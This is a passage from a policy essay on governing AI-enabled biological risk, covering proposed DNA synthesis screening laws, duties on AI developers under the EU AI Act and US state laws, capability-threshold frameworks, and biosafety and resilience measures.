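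The bill also tries to limit the burden on research. Suppliers could offer a faster review to universities with a good record, and would not have to check the customer when a product is clearly harmless. The government would help suppliers with ambiguous cases. Information about customers would be exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act, which matters to companies that want to keep their work secret from competitors.

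According to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026), a bipartisan House bill from August 2026 on the security of nucleic acid synthesis in interstate and foreign commerce went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026) would amend an existing research law to support screening, and House leaders listed it for a floor vote in July. NTI wants Congress to combine H.R. 10197 with the Senate bill and pass the result early in 2027. Legislators in New York and California have also introduced screening bills.

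Unusually, much of the industry wants a law. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists American DNA manufacturers, Nobel laureates and national security specialists among the other signatories. The manufacturers have a commercial reason, because responsible firms have had to compete with others that skip safeguards, as the November policy acknowledges. AI companies have an interest too, because good controls on DNA would reduce the pressure to restrict their models.

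Mehta and Hopkins warn that regulation could entrench large suppliers, which can more easily afford to comply. They want more independent companies to sell screening services, so that small suppliers don't have to build their own systems. They also warn that a mandate could become a paperwork exercise unless officials can measure whether the screening works. NIST and others are now developing tests to measure this.

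Screening needs some secrecy. A list of sequences of concern reveals which parts of biology worry experts. A detailed guide to forbidden biology would create the same problem under a "born secret" law. The Senate bill would let the public suggest additions to the list but requires strong confidentiality standards. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio. The organisation wants 90 percent of suppliers to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests, and legitimate customers to get genetic material cheaply and easily. But it also wants policies and public disclosures to leave would-be attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. A regulator that published every supplier's test results would defeat that purpose, so the public would have to trust audits it could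 not read.

### Duties on AI developers

Laws on AI models apply earlier, before anyone orders DNA. The EU's AI Act imposes the broadest duties in force. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A voluntary code of practice explains these duties in more detail. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks, one of which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers.

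The code gives companies considerable discretion. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published by the AI policy research organisation GovAI in October 2026, finds that companies use different methods, comparisons and reporting formats, so officials can't easily tell which of two models is more dangerous. Companies have also focused on their public versions and paid less consistent attention to vetted access, even though approved users get more help with sensitive biology. GovAI recommends that companies report uplift in a standard format, test how well their safeguards resist misuse, say in advance how they will respond if a model crosses a given threshold, and keep monitoring biological risks after release. Some of these changes would require new guidance or a revised code.

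California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. The act's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a biological weapon, if that help could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, in one incident. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Both laws mainly require companies to explain and follow their own safety plans, and neither specifies which biological questions a model may answer.

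California's definition also excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This exception covers a model that repeats a textbook, but it is unclear how it applies to a model that combines facts from 50 published papers into an assessment nobody has written before. A company could argue that the exception covers the assessment because each fact in it is public. The better reading is probably that the assessment as a whole must be available elsewhere, since expert selection and combination are much of what makes help "expert-level". No court seems to have decided the point.

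Congress has passed no comparable law. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require developers to submit advanced systems to an Energy Department testing programme before deploying them. The department has the nuclear expertise but would have to bring in much of the biological expertise from elsewhere.

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already under discussion. Under Anthropic's draft, outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have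 overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said this wording was not precise enough and that the company would rewrite it.

The "imminent" test would be hard to meet for biology, and a court could reasonably find a model dangerous without finding the danger imminent. A model's answer does no harm until someone has spent weeks or months in a laboratory, and officials would rarely know who that person was. In the Progressive case, Judge Warren accepted that publication would cause direct and immediate harm, but the case concerned a hydrogen bomb and the government had given sworn evidence. For a biological risk, officials would probably have to rely on uplift trials and expert opinion, which have so far left wide uncertainty about what users can do in practice.

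Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and take control in January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although President Trump would still have to sign it. Mandatory DNA screening is probably easier to pass than a law on AI models, because it has sponsors in both parties and extends a requirement his administration already places on federal grantees.

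### Setting responses in advance

A law that names today's models and tests may be out of date by the time it takes effect. In August 2026 RAND proposed nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks, covering access to information, access to materials, detection and deterrence. The proposal's lead author told Axios that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026). This raises the question of what governments should do when a model crosses one.

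Lee and five RAND co-authors (2026) argue in their December report, *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, that governments have no way to tie safeguards to specific advances in these tools and can't respond to a new hazardous ability in near real time. They propose an "if-then" framework that identifies particular abilities, sets a risk threshold for each, and matches it with a policy response. The framework also includes steps that officials can take before a tool reaches the threshold.

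For example, if independent tests showed that a tool could reliably predict how a virus could escape existing treatments, its developer would have to restrict it to vetted users, and health agencies would begin looking for alternative treatments. Until then, scientists could use the tool freely. The government would have prepared the vetting system beforehand, so it would not spend the first year afterward deciding who qualifies.

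Specialists at workshops described in RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* strongly supported this approach and wanted to replace broad hypothetical scenarios with measurable signs of risk. The approach would have helped in 2011, when the government had no agreed response ready for the H5N1 papers.

A rule triggered by a capability threshold is weak because capability is hard to measure, as the trouble with the virology benchmark and Anthropic's CB-2 threshold suggests. Officials also can't recall an open-weight tool if they discover after its release that it has crossed the threshold. The threshold would therefore have to be set well below the dangerous level of ability, which would restrict some tools that would never have reached that level.

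### Guarding materials instead of information

Controls on materials arguably interfere less with science than controls on information do. Classification and model refusals often affect people who were never going to make anything. When a supplier flags a scientist's order, the scientist can still read every paper, discuss the work with colleagues and consult any AI model. The supplier also has more information than a misuse filter does, because it has an order from an identifiable customer and can ask what the order is for.

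Screening also works regardless of whether someone got the knowledge from a stolen report, a library or an open-weight model that refuses nothing. Hong and colleagues gave the novices in their laboratory trial the materials they asked for. Anyone else would have to obtain those materials themselves, and having a better model would not make a supplier approve their order.

DNA screening and laws on AI models do much less to restrain a state programme. A government can build its own production facilities and decide what its laboratories may have. The American and Soviet programmes produced biological weapons before anyone could order synthetic DNA, and they used organisms that occur in nature. Separate laws govern who may keep the most dangerous pathogens, but DNA suppliers have no control over natural sources.

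That objection is correct, but information controls also do little against states, which have the staff to compile the open literature. Natural organisms are a stronger reason to keep some secrets, because production know-how matters most when obtaining the organism isn't the main obstacle. Governments can therefore support DNA screening and still keep their old production records classified.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center propose what they call deterrence by resilience for dangers that screening can't prevent. In their August 2026 report, they argue that AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation are giving more people abilities that only states once had, which makes it harder to deter attacks in the traditional ways. The report covers prevention, including DNA screening, but most of its chapters deal with what happens after prevention fails: detecting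 an outbreak early, working out who caused it, treating people, and keeping medical supplies and industry running. An attacker has less to gain if the target can contain the disease and identify the source. Most of these measures would also help against a natural epidemic, so the money would not be wasted if no attack came. However, they cost far more than checking orders, and a group that wants only to cause panic may not care how quickly the target recovers.

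GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, also from August, deals with accidents. Biosecurity tries to prevent deliberate misuse, while biosafety tries to prevent harm that nobody intended. GovAI expects AI to increase the amount and speed of biological work and to bring in more people with little safety training, such as hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories. Most of them will mean no harm, but they may handle dangerous material without the usual precautions. The report recommends four steps to begin with:

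- Companies should require proof of good biosafety before giving anyone managed access to AI models with high-risk biological abilities.
- Governments should set up a central register of accidents and near misses in work that involves AI.
- Insurers, funders and investors should consider a laboratory's safety standards before supporting it.
- Automated laboratories should have rules for physical containment and for stopping an experiment so that a person can review it.

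Laboratory accidents are better documented than AI-enabled attacks, and they also happen in weapons programmes, as the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk showed. Safety training and records of dangerous material can also expose unauthorised work. GovAI presents biosafety as a foundation for other defences, not a replacement for them, because ordinary accidents are usually much smaller than the catastrophes that biosecurity policy aims to prevent. Its recommendations depend on incentives that laboratories want, such as insurance, grants or access to a powerful model. A secret state programme can do without these incentives, and the one at Sverdlovsk would not have admitted outside inspectors.
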